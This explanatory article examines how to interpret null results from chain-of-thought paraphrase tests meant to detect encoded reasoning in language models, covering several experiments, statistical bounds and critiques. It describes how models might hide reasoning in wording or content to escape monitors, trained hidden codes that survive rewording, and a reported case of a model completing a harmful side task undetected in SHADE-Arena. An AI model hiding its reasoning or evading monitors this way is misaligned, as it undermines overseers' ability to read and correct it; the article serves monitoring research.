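# Interpreting Null Results from Chain-of-Thought Paraphrase Tests

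## How a paraphrase test works and what counts as a null result

Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought (CoT), before they answer a question. In a paraphrase test, a second model, the paraphraser, rewords the chain of thought while keeping its meaning, and the experimenter measures how much the first model's accuracy changes. Safety researchers run these tests because they read chains of thought to catch unwanted behaviour in AI systems. This works only if the model uses the text in roughly the way a human reader would.

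A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Schulz (2025) explains in *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* that the model reads all the text so far, computes a probability for each possible next token, samples one, and repeats. Each pass through the model uses a fixed number of layers, which limits how many sequential steps of calculation it can perform. For a longer calculation, the model has to write intermediate results into the text, where later passes can read them.

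*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives a simple example. The model must work out what share of an invented population owns at least four televisions, given that 30% of people own at least one and 24% of those owners have at least four. In its chain of thought, the model repeats the two facts, multiplies 0.24 by 0.3 to get 7.2%, and ends with the letter of the matching option, (D).

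Everything a model carries forward from one token to the next can be recomputed from the text. In practice the model stores earlier results to save time, but those results depend only on the text. Paraphrase tests rely on this fact. When an experimenter replaces the written steps with other text and lets the model recompute, anything the old steps held survives only if the new text preserves it.

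### Why wording might carry reasoning

Suppose a model is partway through a problem, and its internal computation has already determined whether some quantity is even or odd. It writes its next steps as a list, with bullets if the quantity is even and numbers if it is odd. A later pass can recover the parity from the formatting and use it, though a human reader would see only a list. The choice of format has stored one bit. Synonyms, commas, capital letters and word order can store information in the same way, because language has many ways of saying nearly the same thing.

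Encoded reasoning is the general term for reasoning steps stored in the text in a way that a human reader would not understand and that the model later uses. In *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026) emphasize the model's later use of these steps. The model's progress toward the answer has to depend on a convention that goes beyond the normal meaning of the words, and the model must have learned both to write and to read that convention.

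A chain of thought can mislead even if it contains no encoded reasoning. In post-hoc reasoning, the model arrives at its answer before the chain or early in it, and the written steps only justify that answer. In latent computation, which Liu and colleagues call internalised reasoning, the model reasons in its activations (the numbers that its layers compute) without expressing that reasoning in the text. *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (2026) also distinguishes encoded reasoning from hidden messaging, where a model conceals a known piece of information inside other text but does no computing in that format. Openly illegible text also counts as encoded reasoning if the model reasons with it.

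Human writing contains very little encoded reasoning, so a model would probably have to learn it after pretraining. Roger and Greenblatt (2023), in *Preventing Language Models from Hiding Their Reasoning*, describe two incentives that might lead a model to do so, and Lanham and colleagues describe nearly the same two. Each incentive combines a reward for correct answers with a penalty on some of the text that leads to them.

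One penalty is for length, since human raters may prefer short responses and developers pay for every token a model writes. A model that needs six steps but scores better when it writes three could benefit from encoding the other three in the wording of the steps it writes.

The other penalty is for disapproved content. Roger and Greenblatt mention cases where the rewarded answer is the one that pleases the rater, even if it is wrong. Working out what the rater would like to hear raises the model's score, but writing that step in plain words lowers it. A code would let the model use the step without stating it in plain words. Rewards and penalties that favor some forms of written reasoning over others are called optimization pressure.

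*Steganography in Chain of Thought Reasoning* (2022), a forum essay, sketches how a model could come to encode information in its wording without any intention to deceive. A developer samples many chains from a model, keeps the ones that led to success, and trains the model on them. Small choices of wording are noise at first, but some happen to correlate with information that helps on the task. Chains with those choices succeed slightly more often, so training makes the choices more common. Developers often add a penalty for drifting away from the original model's behavior. According to the essay, this penalty steers the correlation toward places where the original model had no strong preference between phrasings. Readers would also tend not to notice anything in those places.

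A commenter on the essay expected the information to end up in the text's content instead of its phrasing. Language models have much firmer habits of grammar than of content, so the same penalty should discourage changes in phrasing more than changes in content. Neither side had experimental evidence, and the author replied that a demonstration would settle the matter better than argument.

The disagreement matters for what a paraphrase test can find. A surface code is information carried by wording, punctuation or formatting, and a paraphrase can change it. A content-level code is information carried by the chain's content or the order of that content, such as which of two equally good checks the model chooses to run. A faithful paraphrase preserves the content, so it also preserves this kind of code.

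### Four ways to run the test

Every version of the test needs questions with known answers, a paraphraser, and a comparison run that uses the original wording. Lanham and colleagues prompted their paraphraser to rewrite each passage "conveying exactly the same information but using different wording". They also withheld the original question from it. A paraphraser given the question might solve it, and the reworded chain would then contain help that the original did not.

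A paraphraser can also make the opposite mistake and drop a step. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) uses a third model as a judge, giving it the problem and both versions of the chain to check whether their reasoning steps are logically equivalent. This guards against damage to the visible reasoning, but it doesn't establish that the paraphrase removed a hidden code.

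**Partial rewording.** Lanham and colleagues reword the opening of a chain and let the model finish:

1. The model writes a complete chain of thought.
2. The experimenter cuts the chain after its first sentence, then after its second, and so on.
3. The paraphraser rewords everything before the cut.
4. The model continues from the reworded opening, writes the rest of the chain itself, and answers.

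The experimenter compares accuracy after a reworded opening with accuracy after the original chain. In the television problem, the cut might fall just after the two percentages, so the model still has to do the multiplication. If the original opening also held a surface code that the multiplication relied on, the model has to continue without it. It may still get the right answer, because it can work out the lost step again in the text it has yet to write. *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (2026) uses a similar manipulation for a different purpose, rewording the first half of a chain and giving it to the model as the start of its own reasoning.

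**Full replacement.** Here the paraphraser rewords the whole chain, and the model must answer from the new version without writing any more reasoning. The comparison is between answers given after the original chain and answers given after its replacement. Liu and colleagues measure this with probabilities. Write p_orig for the probability that the model assigns to its original answer after the original chain, and p_para for the probability of that same answer after the reworded chain. Their score is

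Para = (log p_para − log p_orig) / −(log p_para + log p_orig)

A score of zero means that the rewording made no difference, and the score approaches −1 as p_para approaches zero. The score is not proportional to the fall in probability. A fall from 0.9 to 0.5 scores about −0.74, while a smaller fall from 0.99 to 0.9 scores about −0.83, even though a model at 0.9 still gives the same answer nine times in ten. The score can therefore be strongly negative even when accuracy barely drops.

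Full replacement has a more basic problem, which is why Lanham and colleagues avoided it. Models almost always state their answer in the last steps of the chain. A faithful paraphrase of "the correct answer is choice (D)" still names (D), so the model only has to copy it. Even if the model needed a hidden code to reach (D), it used that code while writing the original chain, and the paraphrase gives the result in plain English. The test therefore cannot show whether a code existed, because accuracy stays the same either way. Deleting the last sentence helps only if nothing earlier gives the answer away. In the television problem, the figure of 7.2% would remain, and it matches only one of the options.

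The experimenter can also paraphrase the reasoning while the model is still producing it. The model writes a passage and stops, a paraphraser rewords the passage, and the model continues from the new version instead of its own. This repeats until the model reaches an answer. The experimenter then compares the result with an ordinary, uninterrupted run. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover et al., 2026) calls a model "paraphrase invariant" if it behaves and performs similarly under this treatment.

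Sheffield and colleagues point out that a model could do a lot of hidden reasoning between two of the paraphraser's interventions and then write the result in plain words. The paraphraser would destroy the hidden steps only after the model had used them, and it would preserve the result. Full replacement has the same problem on a larger scale. Paraphrasing more often shortens the intervals between interventions but takes more computation, because the model must recompute its stored results each time the text changes.

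Paraphrasing the reasoning while the model is still writing it can also lower accuracy even if the original wording carried no hidden information. The model may do worse because it repeatedly finds unfamiliar text in place of its own, and the interruptions may hurt as well. A useful control stops the model at the same points but returns its own words unchanged, which separates the effect of interruption from the effect of rewording.

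The paraphraser can also do more than reword. Sheffield and colleagues imagine one that replaces a 20-digit number with a different random number if the original has no clear origin in the context. A paraphraser told to keep all the information would copy the number exactly, along with anything stored in its digits.

The remaining design, retraining, moves the rewording into training data. The experimenter collects chains from a reasoning model and has the paraphraser reword them. The experimenter then trains one copy of a base model (a model not yet trained in reasoning) on the original chains and a second copy on the reworded ones. Both copies answer new questions, each writing its own chain from start to finish, and the experimenter compares their accuracy. Sheffield and colleagues report that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, used this design in its system card for the model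 Mythos.

The retraining test trains a new model on reworded chains and then evaluates it without rewording its reasoning, so it matters much less how unusual the reworded text looks to a model. However, this test measures whether reworded chains teach a new model as well as the originals do. The model that wrote the originals never has to reason from a reworded chain, so the test gives only indirect evidence about that model's own use of wording.

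### What counts as a null result

A null result means that there is no detectable difference between the original and the reworded condition. Most of these experiments measure accuracy, the share of questions that the model answers correctly. If rewording turned ten right answers wrong and ten wrong answers right, accuracy would not change, but counting how often the model gives the same answer as before would reveal the changes. Lanham and colleagues also record that rate, but they use it to look for a hidden code in the chain. If the rate stays flat or falls as the paraphraser rewords more of the chain, the rewording may have broken such a code. The rate needs its own baseline, because a model that reasons twice about the same question, with no rewording, will sometimes give different answers.

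People easily go from saying that an experiment found no difference to saying that any difference is smaller than X. The second claim is about the model, at least for the tasks and paraphraser tested, rather than just the experiment, and it needs a calculation to support it.

Two laboratories could each find 80% accuracy with both original and reworded chains, the first using 200 questions per condition and the second 5,000. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in accuracy is the range of true differences that the data do not rule out at that level. If the conditions are treated as independent samples, this interval extends about 8 percentage points either side of zero for the first laboratory and about 1.6 for the second. Both results are null, but a 7-point fall in accuracy remains possible in the first, while the second rules out a fall of 2 points.

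An experiment can establish such a bound even when it detects a difference. If a large experiment finds a fall of 1 point, with an interval from 0.5 to 1.5, it has detected a difference and shown that the difference is small. An experimenter who wants to claim that rewording does no important harm should choose X in advance, as the largest fall that would still be unimportant, and then check that the whole interval is below X. A power calculation gives the number of questions needed for a given X.

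One natural way to choose X is to compare the fall in accuracy with the CoT uplift, which is the model's accuracy with written reasoning minus its accuracy when it must answer at once (no-CoT accuracy). If written reasoning raises accuracy from 30% to 80%, a fall of less than 2 points is less than 4% of the uplift. If it raises accuracy from 77% to 80%, the same fall could be most of the uplift.

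Even a tight bound on lost accuracy limits only one symptom of encoded reasoning. If a model stores no information in the wording of its reasoning, its accuracy should stay the same when a faithful paraphraser rewords that reasoning. But unchanged accuracy is evidence against encoded reasoning only to the extent that encoded reasoning would have made accuracy fall. Interpreting a null result therefore requires knowing which hypotheses predict unchanged accuracy.

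## The case that unchanged accuracy counts against encoded reasoning

If a model gets questions right partly because of information stored in its choice of words, then paraphrasing its reasoning should destroy some of that information and lower its accuracy. Researchers have tried this on models ranging from a 2023 chat assistant to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, and accuracy hardly changed. Those who find this reassuring conclude that little of the benefit of written reasoning comes from its wording.

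### Why a null result should count for something

Written reasoning makes current models much more accurate. *Conceptual Steganography* (2026), a paper about a code designed to survive rewording, tests three reasoning models without a chain of thought. Their accuracy falls by 28 to 43 percentage points on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, and by 20 to 33 points on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Something about the text must account for a benefit this large.

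A chain of thought could improve accuracy through its content, meaning the steps that a human reader would follow, or through its wording. It could also help through its length, since every extra token gives the model another pass in which to compute, whatever the token is. Paraphrasing keeps the content, changes the wording and leaves the length roughly the same. If most of the benefit came from the wording, paraphrasing should remove most of it. If accuracy doesn't change, the benefit must come from something the paraphrase preserved, and the most obvious candidate is the content.

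A paraphrase test doesn't require the experimenter to find the code or know where to look for it. Classical methods for detecting hidden messages compare a suspect text with samples of text that contain no hidden message. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, point out that this is circular for chains of thought, because collecting chains without a code requires already knowing which chains contain one. Another model asked whether a chain looks suspicious can miss a code that looks normal, or flag strange text that is a harmless by-product of training.

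Anwar and colleagues propose looking instead at what a model does with the text. A model uses a code because the code helps it achieve something, so that benefit has to show up eventually in the model's actions. A paraphrase test follows the same logic. In their comparison of detection methods, they say the retraining version of the test can catch even a code that is statistically indistinguishable from ordinary text, but not codes that resist paraphrasing.

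Most flaws in a paraphrase test lower accuracy. The paraphraser may drop a step, introduce an error, or write in a style that the model handles badly. Any of these can lower accuracy even in a model that never used encoded reasoning, so a drop is hard to interpret. A null result is less exposed to these problems, because accuracy held up despite any that occurred. The main exception is a paraphraser that adds help of its own, which could hide a drop caused by removing encoded reasoning.

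How much a null result should change anyone's mind also depends on how likely encoded reasoning was beforehand. *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* reports that models learn hidden messaging and openly illegible reasoning more easily than reasoning inside text that looks like an innocent answer to an unrelated task. The paper cites no earlier demonstration of this last skill, and the nearest result was a model that tracked a binary variable through a few updates. If a model's chains read as ordinary language, encoding reasoning in them would require something like this hardest skill. But models have learned the two easier skills during reinforcement learning against a monitor, so the starting estimate shouldn't be zero.

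A null result is strong evidence against encoded reasoning only if the test would probably have detected it. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose someone starts with a 10% chance that wording carries a large part of a model's CoT uplift. Suppose the test would detect a fall in accuracy in 80% of the cases where it does, and would find no fall in 95% of the cases where wording carries nothing. A null result then lowers the 10% to about 2%. If the test would detect a fall in only 20% of the cases where wording carries a large part, the same result lowers the 10% only to about 9%.

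### The 2023 experiment

Lanham and colleagues ran the first version on a 175-billion-parameter dialog assistant trained with human ratings of its responses. They used eight multiple-choice tasks on which they expected written reasoning to help. Three were sets of school science questions. The others were algebra word problems, logic questions from China's civil service examination, a broad collection of exam questions, questions about common misconceptions, and choosing how a passage continues.

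The model wrote 100 chains of thought for each question, sampled with enough randomness that they differed. The chains were short by today's standards, averaging four sentences, and 89% had between three and six. The paraphraser reworded openings of every length, and the model then finished each chain.

Lanham and colleagues reasoned that if phrasing carried a major part of the gain from chain of thought, paraphrasing should reduce or eliminate that gain. But rewording the opening of the chain left accuracy close to that of the original on almost all of the tasks, at almost every length of opening. They concluded that the particular phrasing was unlikely to encode the information behind the gains.

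One of their examples illustrates what the paraphraser did. The original chain compares light and sound, states that their only similarity is that both are waves, and gives option (C) as the answer. The reworded version omits the letter and ends by stressing that the two differ in many fundamental ways. This is a fairly loose paraphrase, and a model that still answers correctly given paraphrases like this isn't depending on exact phrasing. But the sentence about which waves are electromagnetic loses only a comma, so a code in that sentence could have survived.

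The experiment provides little evidence about current models. Nobody had trained this assistant to solve hard problems through long reasoning, so there was little pressure on it to develop a code, and its reasoning was only a few sentences long. Written reasoning also added less than 5 points to its accuracy on most of the tasks, which left little for a hidden code to explain. Lanham and colleagues didn't present the test as conclusive. They meant each of their tests to rule out one way a chain could be unfaithful, and noted that they had no independent view of the model's real reasoning to check the results against.

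### Training a model on reworded reasoning

Reasoning models are a harder case because they write much longer chains and their developers train them with reinforcement learning, which rewards right answers and leaves the model considerable freedom in how it reaches them. In 2025 Roger, who co-wrote the earlier hidden-reasoning paper with Greenblatt, tested an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, saved partway through training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 credits him with the procedure Anthropic has used since.

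Roger first considered rewording the chain while the model was still writing it. In an exploratory run, he asked the model to divide its thoughts into tagged blocks, with no rewording, and its accuracy on mathematics problems dropped by 7%. Because the format change alone lowered accuracy, he used the retraining design instead. He collected 10,000 chains in which the checkpoint had solved a mathematics problem correctly, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, reword them. He then trained two copies of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's base model, one on the original chains and one on the reworded chains, with the final answers included, and tested both on 1,500 questions from the MATH benchmark.

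Roger told the paraphraser to standardize the text in certain ways and use very common formatting, because an unusual style could have made the paraphrased chains harder to learn from for reasons unrelated to encoded reasoning. He also had it sample its wording at random so that it wouldn't always replace the same phrase with the same new one. If a paraphrase was more than 25% longer or shorter than the original, which happened about one time in ten, he removed both versions from the experiment.

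The two copies scored almost the same. Roger took this as strong evidence that encoded reasoning played no significant role in the checkpoint's performance on MATH.

His published examples make the result more impressive than the numbers alone do. One problem asks for the cosecant of 330 degrees. The original chain correctly finds −2, then hesitates with remarks such as "Actually, hang on" before checking the calculation again. The paraphraser turned this hesitation into "This is wrong". The copy trained on such chains makes the same abrupt rejections in its own reasoning. Although its training text repeatedly dismissed correct results and was written in a style quite unlike the original, it was still about as accurate as the copy trained on the model's own words.

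Roger tried several variations:

- **Weaker base models.** He repeated the experiment with four weaker base models. All of them did much worse overall, but for each one it made little difference whether the chains were original or reworded. If the originals held a code that only a capable model could learn to read, they should have had an advantage with the strongest base model and lost it with the weaker ones. There was no sign of this pattern.
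- **Missing words.** With one of the weaker base models, he deleted words at random instead of rewording, since a fragile code should break when words go missing. Deleting 5% of the words reduced accuracy slightly, and deleting 20% reduced it a lot. But the loss was about the same for original and reworded chains. Roger called this ambiguous, because base models struggle to imitate badly damaged text in any case.
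- **No reasoning.** He also trained copies on empty chains and on chains that just count from 1 to 3,000. Both did poorly, so the model needed actual reasoning to do well.

A further variation fits the reassuring view less well. Roger cut the chains into pieces before rewording them and changed the prompt slightly. The resulting chains were less consistent in style, and accuracy was slightly lower than with the first method. Roger put the standard error of each accuracy figure at about 1 point but thought the drop was probably real, since it recurred across several base models.

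The drop was small. It could mean that rewording whole chains had left part of a code intact and that rewording in pieces broke more of it. It could also have a more ordinary cause. Inconsistent text is harder to learn from, and Roger hadn't applied his length filter to these chains, so some of them had probably lost or gained content. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

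Roger also acknowledged a weakness in the retraining design. Encoded reasoning might have helped the original model during training by letting it discover good methods that it later wrote out in plain words. A copy trained on reworded chains would then inherit the methods without needing the code. Roger thought this would be surprising, since the code would have to be useful for learning but unnecessary afterwards. Even if this happened, the visible text would be enough to support the model's final performance.

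Roger looked for encoded reasoning in mathematics, where a model has nothing to hide, because written reasoning helps more there than almost anywhere else, and because AI companies do a lot of reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming. He had in mind some people's hypothesis that even mild pressure on length would produce a lot of hidden reasoning, because English is a very inefficient way to store information. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's training included control over the length of its chains, and Roger thought his results mostly ruled this hypothesis out. He agreed that someone should repeat the experiment with tighter limits, since all his chains came from runs with a fairly generous length budget.

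### From a small gap to a bound

In the discussion that followed, a commenter pointed out that rewording might translate a code instead of destroying it. For example, if the original model writes an equation after every numbered list, and the paraphraser turns every numbered list into a bulleted one, a new model could learn to write an equation after every bulleted list.

Roger agreed that this could happen if the paraphraser's changes were perfectly regular. But the convention would break if the paraphraser always wrote bulleted lists, whatever the original had, or chose between the two kinds of list at random. He saw both standardization and random variation in the reworded chains, though he couldn't say exactly how much of the original structure was lost. He therefore made the modest assumption that rewording had broken at least 20% of the link between wording and later reasoning, and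 worked out what would follow.

Write *E* for the number of accuracy points that the model owes to encoded reasoning, *b* for the share of the code that rewording breaks, and *g* for the gap in accuracy between the two copies. If the loss is proportional to the damage, then

g = b × E, so E = g / b

If *b* is at least 20%, *E* is at most five times *g*. Roger put this limit at about 7 points, which implies an observed gap *g* of roughly 1.4 points. CoT raised accuracy on the same problems by more than 50 points. On these assumptions, encoded reasoning accounts for no more than about a seventh of the gain from written reasoning.

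The table shows how the answer depends on *b*, for the gap that Roger's figures imply and for a larger one.

| Share of the code that rewording breaks | Points due to encoding, if the gap is 1.4 | Points due to encoding, if the gap is 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 1.4 | 5 |
| 50% | 2.8 | 10 |
| 20% | 7 | 25 |
| 10% | 14 | 50 |
| 5% | 28 | more than the whole uplift |

If wording accounted for the full 50-point uplift, *b* would have to be 2.8% to produce a gap of 1.4 points. More than 97% of the code would then have to survive a paraphraser that rewrites most sentences, adds its own labels and varies its choices at random, so the argument has some force even for people who don't trust the paraphraser very much.

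The right-hand column shows why Roger said that a gap of about 5 points on a new model would make him very concerned, even though a fall of that size might look minor in a table of benchmark scores. Multiplied by five, the gap would allow encoded reasoning to supply 25 points, or about half of a 50-point uplift. It would then be much more plausible that most of the reasoning was encoded. A later experiment could therefore contradict the reassuring reading.

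The bound has three weaknesses. The 20% is Roger's judgment from reading examples, not a measurement. The formula also multiplies the sampling error in the 1.4 by five. Finally, it assumes that breaking a fifth of a code removes a fifth of its benefit. For a long hidden calculation, the formula probably overstates the contribution of encoding, because one corrupted step can ruin every later step. For a code that stores the same information in several places, the formula would understate the contribution, because breaking a fifth of the code might remove none of its benefit.

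Roger himself raised another complication: reasoning may have diminishing returns. If it does, most of the reasoning could be encoded even though encoding adds little accuracy. Suppose the first twentieth of the model's reasoning is plain and supplies 45 of the 50 points, and the rest supplies the other 5. If all of the later reasoning were in code, encoding would account for only 5 points, well within the bound, but nineteen twentieths of the reasoning would be hidden.

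He wasn't sure how much this undermined the argument. He worried most about a model that could reason without revealing what it was reasoning about. In the example, the model still needs its plain steps to get most of the benefit, and a reader could tell from those steps what it was working on. I think this reply, on its own terms, eases the worry about a model that encodes all of its reasoning, but does much less to ease it about a model that adds a short hidden step to an otherwise faithful chain.

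The bound also covers only surface codes, which are codes in the wording. Roger was more worried about codes in the content, which rewording would preserve, but he guessed that current models use these as little as they use surface codes. His experiment supports this guess only indirectly. If heavy training on mathematics didn't produce a code in the wording, that is a reason to doubt that it produced a subtler one in the content, but a weak reason if models can encode reasoning more easily in content.

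### Tests on newer models

Anthropic has repeated the retraining test on much stronger models. In February 2026, it used 11,000 mathematics chains and a paraphraser based on Claude Sonnet 4 to test Claude Opus 4.6. A new prompt led the paraphraser to copy long stretches of text less often than Roger's prompt had. The two retrained copies performed very similarly on AIME 2025, a competition for strong high-school students. In April 2026, Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview with 9,000 chains, the same paraphraser and an internal mathematics benchmark, and again found very similar accuracy.

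In both cases the chains came from an earlier checkpoint, not the finished model. Anthropic expected the finished models to give similar results, because most of the reinforcement learning had already happened and it thought encoded reasoning would emerge gradually, if at all.

These repeats make it less likely that Roger's result was a quirk of one checkpoint, and using a better paraphraser partly addresses the concern about copied wording. But the experiments are not independent, because the same company ran all three with the same basic design, on mathematics, and with one of its own models as the paraphraser. A flaw in that design would affect all three.

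Neither of two system cards that Anthropic published later in 2026 has a heading for a paraphrase test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, from June, lists other evaluations of how well people can monitor the model's reasoning, and describes that reasoning as somewhat denser and harder to interpret than in earlier models, with more jargon. The other is Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July. Dense jargon isn't necessarily a code, but it makes the earlier observation that the chains read like ordinary language less reliable for newer models.

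Anthropic has also used the null result as part of a larger safety argument. Its *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 considers whether the model could plan something harmful without anyone noticing. The report concedes that models often leave important information out of their written reasoning. But it argues that if the model doesn't write legibly about a topic, the model can't use the chain to think about that topic step by step. Any thinking about that topic has to fit within the model's forward passes (its individual runs through the network), which severely limits how sophisticated the thinking can be.

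The paraphrase test supports this claim with evidence that the model doesn't use its text in ways that humans can't read. The evidence comes only from mathematics, so Anthropic needs a reason to extend it to sabotage. It argues that mathematics is one of the heavily trained areas where hidden reasoning should help most. If a code didn't develop there, it is less likely to have developed where it would help less. Anthropic adds that it doesn't directly reward its models in training for making their reasoning look a certain way.

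This argument is reasonable for codes that arise because they save space or improve accuracy, but weaker for codes that arise because they hide something, since a model has no reason to conceal its steps in mathematics. For codes that hide something, the paraphrase test adds little, and Anthropic has to rely on its account of how it trained the model. Anthropic also allows for a kind of hidden computation that rewording can't disrupt. Claude Opus 4.6 gets a limited benefit from meaningless filler text, apparently by computing in parallel while it processes the tokens. In the later system card, Anthropic warned that even if Claude Mythos Preview has no encoded reasoning, it may still leave out information useful to a monitor.

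## The case that unchanged accuracy settles little

Critics of the reassuring reading only have to show that accuracy could have stayed the same even if models did encode their reasoning. A commenter on Roger's experiment asked how anyone could tell a paraphraser that failed to break the link between wording and later reasoning from a model that had no such link. Either one would produce two copies with the same accuracy. Anwar and colleagues later developed this question into a detailed criticism of the retraining design, arguing that the design leaves a null result uninterpretable.

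### What has to happen before accuracy falls

A paraphrase test detects encoded reasoning only if four things are true:

1. The chain of thought contains a code.
2. The rewording removes the code.
3. The model needs the code to answer the test questions correctly.
4. The loss of accuracy is large enough for the experiment to detect.

If a code exists but any of the other conditions fails, the result is null even though the model is encoding its reasoning.

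In the earlier example, a model stores a quantity's parity in its choice of bullets or numbers. A paraphraser that keeps the list format preserves the hidden bit. One that turns the list into a paragraph destroys the bit, but the model may be able to work out the parity again from figures in the text, so accuracy doesn't fall. And if the parity matters for only one question in a hundred, losing it lowers accuracy by at most one percentage point, which an experiment with 200 questions would almost certainly miss. In each case the experimenter would report a null result, even though the model had encoded the parity in its formatting.

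Anwar and colleagues showed that paraphrasing can fail to remove even very simple codes. They trained a model to write summaries of loan applications that secretly conveyed the applicant's nationality, and to accept or reject applicants from the summaries alone. In this invented setting, nationality determined the correct decision, so a model that couldn't read the code would be right only about 70% of the time. They trained in six codes, one at a time, and the model was always right with each. They then had a paraphraser reword the summaries, using a version of Roger's prompt adapted for non-mathematical text. With three of the six codes, accuracy stayed at 100%. A paraphrase test would have given a null result for those three codes, even though the model's accuracy depended on them.

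They acknowledge that this doesn't show that rewording will always fail, only that it can. They taught the model its codes from explicit examples, and a code that emerged during reinforcement learning might be messier and easier to break. Loan summaries also give a writer more choice about what to include than mathematics does.

Another of their experiments shows how a text can lose information without affecting the answers. They scrambled words in chains of thought with a simple letter-substitution cipher that leaves digits unchanged. A model given the scrambled chains could still predict the answers about as well as one given the originals, because the numbers were intact. But it became much worse at telling whether a chain contained a remark such as "I am in evaluation mode". Similarly, if a model used a code to keep track of whether someone was testing it, a paraphrase test that measures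 accuracy on mathematics wouldn't detect the code's removal, because the model wouldn't need the code to solve the problems.

The retraining design also requires the copy trained on the original chains to learn the code from them. Anwar and colleagues point out that it may fail to do so from a limited set of chains. If neither copy learns the code, both will score the same, even if the original model used one. When a commenter raised this problem, Roger replied that the copy trained on the original chains was nearly as accurate as the model that wrote them. If a code had added many points to that model's accuracy and the copy had failed to learn it, the copy would have scored much lower. This reply is convincing for a code with a large effect on accuracy, but the copy could still have failed to learn a code that added only a point or two.

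Some hidden reasoning doesn't involve a code. Another commenter on Roger's experiment described a model with a strong bias toward some conclusion and a tendency not to disclose that bias. It could write a series of respectable reasons that support that conclusion. A paraphraser would reword the reasons without changing the argument, so the model would reach the same conclusion, and a reader who understood every sentence would still be wrong about why.

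Lanham and colleagues tested several explanations of how written reasoning might help a model, but acknowledged that they didn't know whether their list was complete. They mentioned, but didn't test, the possibility that writing in a careful style prompts a model to answer more carefully, whatever the steps contain. Ruling out wording therefore doesn't establish that the benefit comes from the visible steps, unless every other explanation has also been ruled out.

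### How much a null result should change the odds

Lanham and colleagues also wrote that, without knowing how the model really reasons, they couldn't say how much weight each of their tests deserved. That doesn't make a null result uninterpretable, because a result can be compatible with two explanations but more likely under one of them.

A calculation with invented inputs shows how much a null result should count. Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a model encodes reasoning in its chains. If it does, there is a 70% chance that the rewording removes the code, a 50% chance that the task needs it, and an 80% chance that the effect is large enough to see. If the model has no code, the test still shows a drop in accuracy 5% of the time, by chance or because the paraphraser damaged the visible reasoning.

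1. The test detects real encoding with probability 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.28.
2. If the model is encoding its reasoning, the probability of a null result is 1 − 0.28 = 0.72.
3. If it isn't, the probability of a null result is 1 − 0.05 = 0.95.
4. The likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the result favors one hypothesis over the other, is 0.72 / 0.95 = 0.76.
5. The starting odds are 0.1 / 0.9 = 0.111. Multiplying by 0.76 gives 0.084, which is a probability of 0.084 / 1.084, or about 8%.

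So the null result has lowered a 10% belief to about 8%. With a 0.95 chance for each of the three conditions, the test would detect real encoding 86% of the time, and the same null result would lower the belief to about 1.6%. (The second step ignores falls that occur by chance when a code exists but the test has failed to detect it. Including them changes the 8% only slightly, to 7.4%.)

| Code removed | Task needs it | Effect visible | Real encoding detected | A 10% belief becomes |
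| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 86% | 1.6% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 50% | 5.5% |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 28% | 7.8% |
| 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 18% | 8.7% |

One weak condition is enough to spoil the test. In the second row, the paraphraser is perfect and the experiment is large enough to detect any effect, but the task has only a 50% chance of needing the code, so the belief can't fall below 5.5%. In the last row, the experimenter has chosen the task well and asked plenty of questions, but this helps little because the paraphraser usually leaves the code in place.

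Multiplying the three chances is valid only if each is calculated assuming that the earlier conditions hold. Ignoring this could make the test look better than it is. For example, a model might store the information it depends on most in several places, which would make the most useful codes the hardest to remove. An estimate of how often rewording removes a typical code would then be too high for the codes that affect accuracy.

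Repeating the test helps if the repeats can miss a code for different reasons. With the inputs above, three independent null results on the same model would lower the probability of a code from 10% to 4.6%. But if the same paraphraser leaves the same code in place every time, the second and third results add almost no evidence.

A fall in accuracy would be much more informative than a null result. With the same inputs, it would raise the belief from 10% to 38%. The size of that increase depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. If the paraphraser damaged legitimate reasoning often enough to raise that rate to 20%, a fall would raise the belief only to about 13%, and a null result would lower it only to about 9%.

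*Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* reports that steganographic reasoning is hard to learn, which could justify a lower starting probability that the model has a code. Someone who starts at 2% ends at about 1.5% with the first set of inputs. That person can reasonably be confident that the model has no code, but held most of that confidence before the test.

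Defenders and critics may also choose different inputs because they ask different questions. Roger asked whether encoded reasoning supplies much of the accuracy a model gains on mathematics from writing out its steps. If it does, the task needs the code by definition, and the effect of removing it should be easy to see. With the first chance left at 0.7, the second set to 1 and the third to 0.95, a null result lowers the 10% belief to about 4%. A critic who asks whether the model has any code it could use for any purpose can't make those assumptions. The same null result is therefore fairly good evidence on Roger's question and poor evidence on the critic's.

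### Accepting the result but not its reach

A more modest objection is that the null result holds for the model and task tested but is no evidence about others. Anthropic words its own conclusion almost this narrowly. For both Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, it concludes that any information the paraphraser failed to preserve made no meaningful contribution to the model's performance. It then infers that most of the information the model uses on mathematics tasks is probably understandable to humans. The first conclusion follows from the data, but the second also requires that humans could understand whatever the paraphraser did preserve, which would not be true of a content-level code.

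The system card for Claude Mythos Preview also describes behavior that a test on mathematics couldn't have revealed. In SHADE-Arena, a set of tests in which a model must complete an ordinary task and a harmful side task without alerting a monitor, the model succeeded undetected about 4–5% of the time, even though the monitor could read its reasoning. When the model could reason at length, its reasoning tended to stay on the ordinary task without naming the side task. It may have planned the side task in its activations, or the side task may have needed little planning. The null result on mathematics doesn't help decide between these explanations because it concerns a different task.

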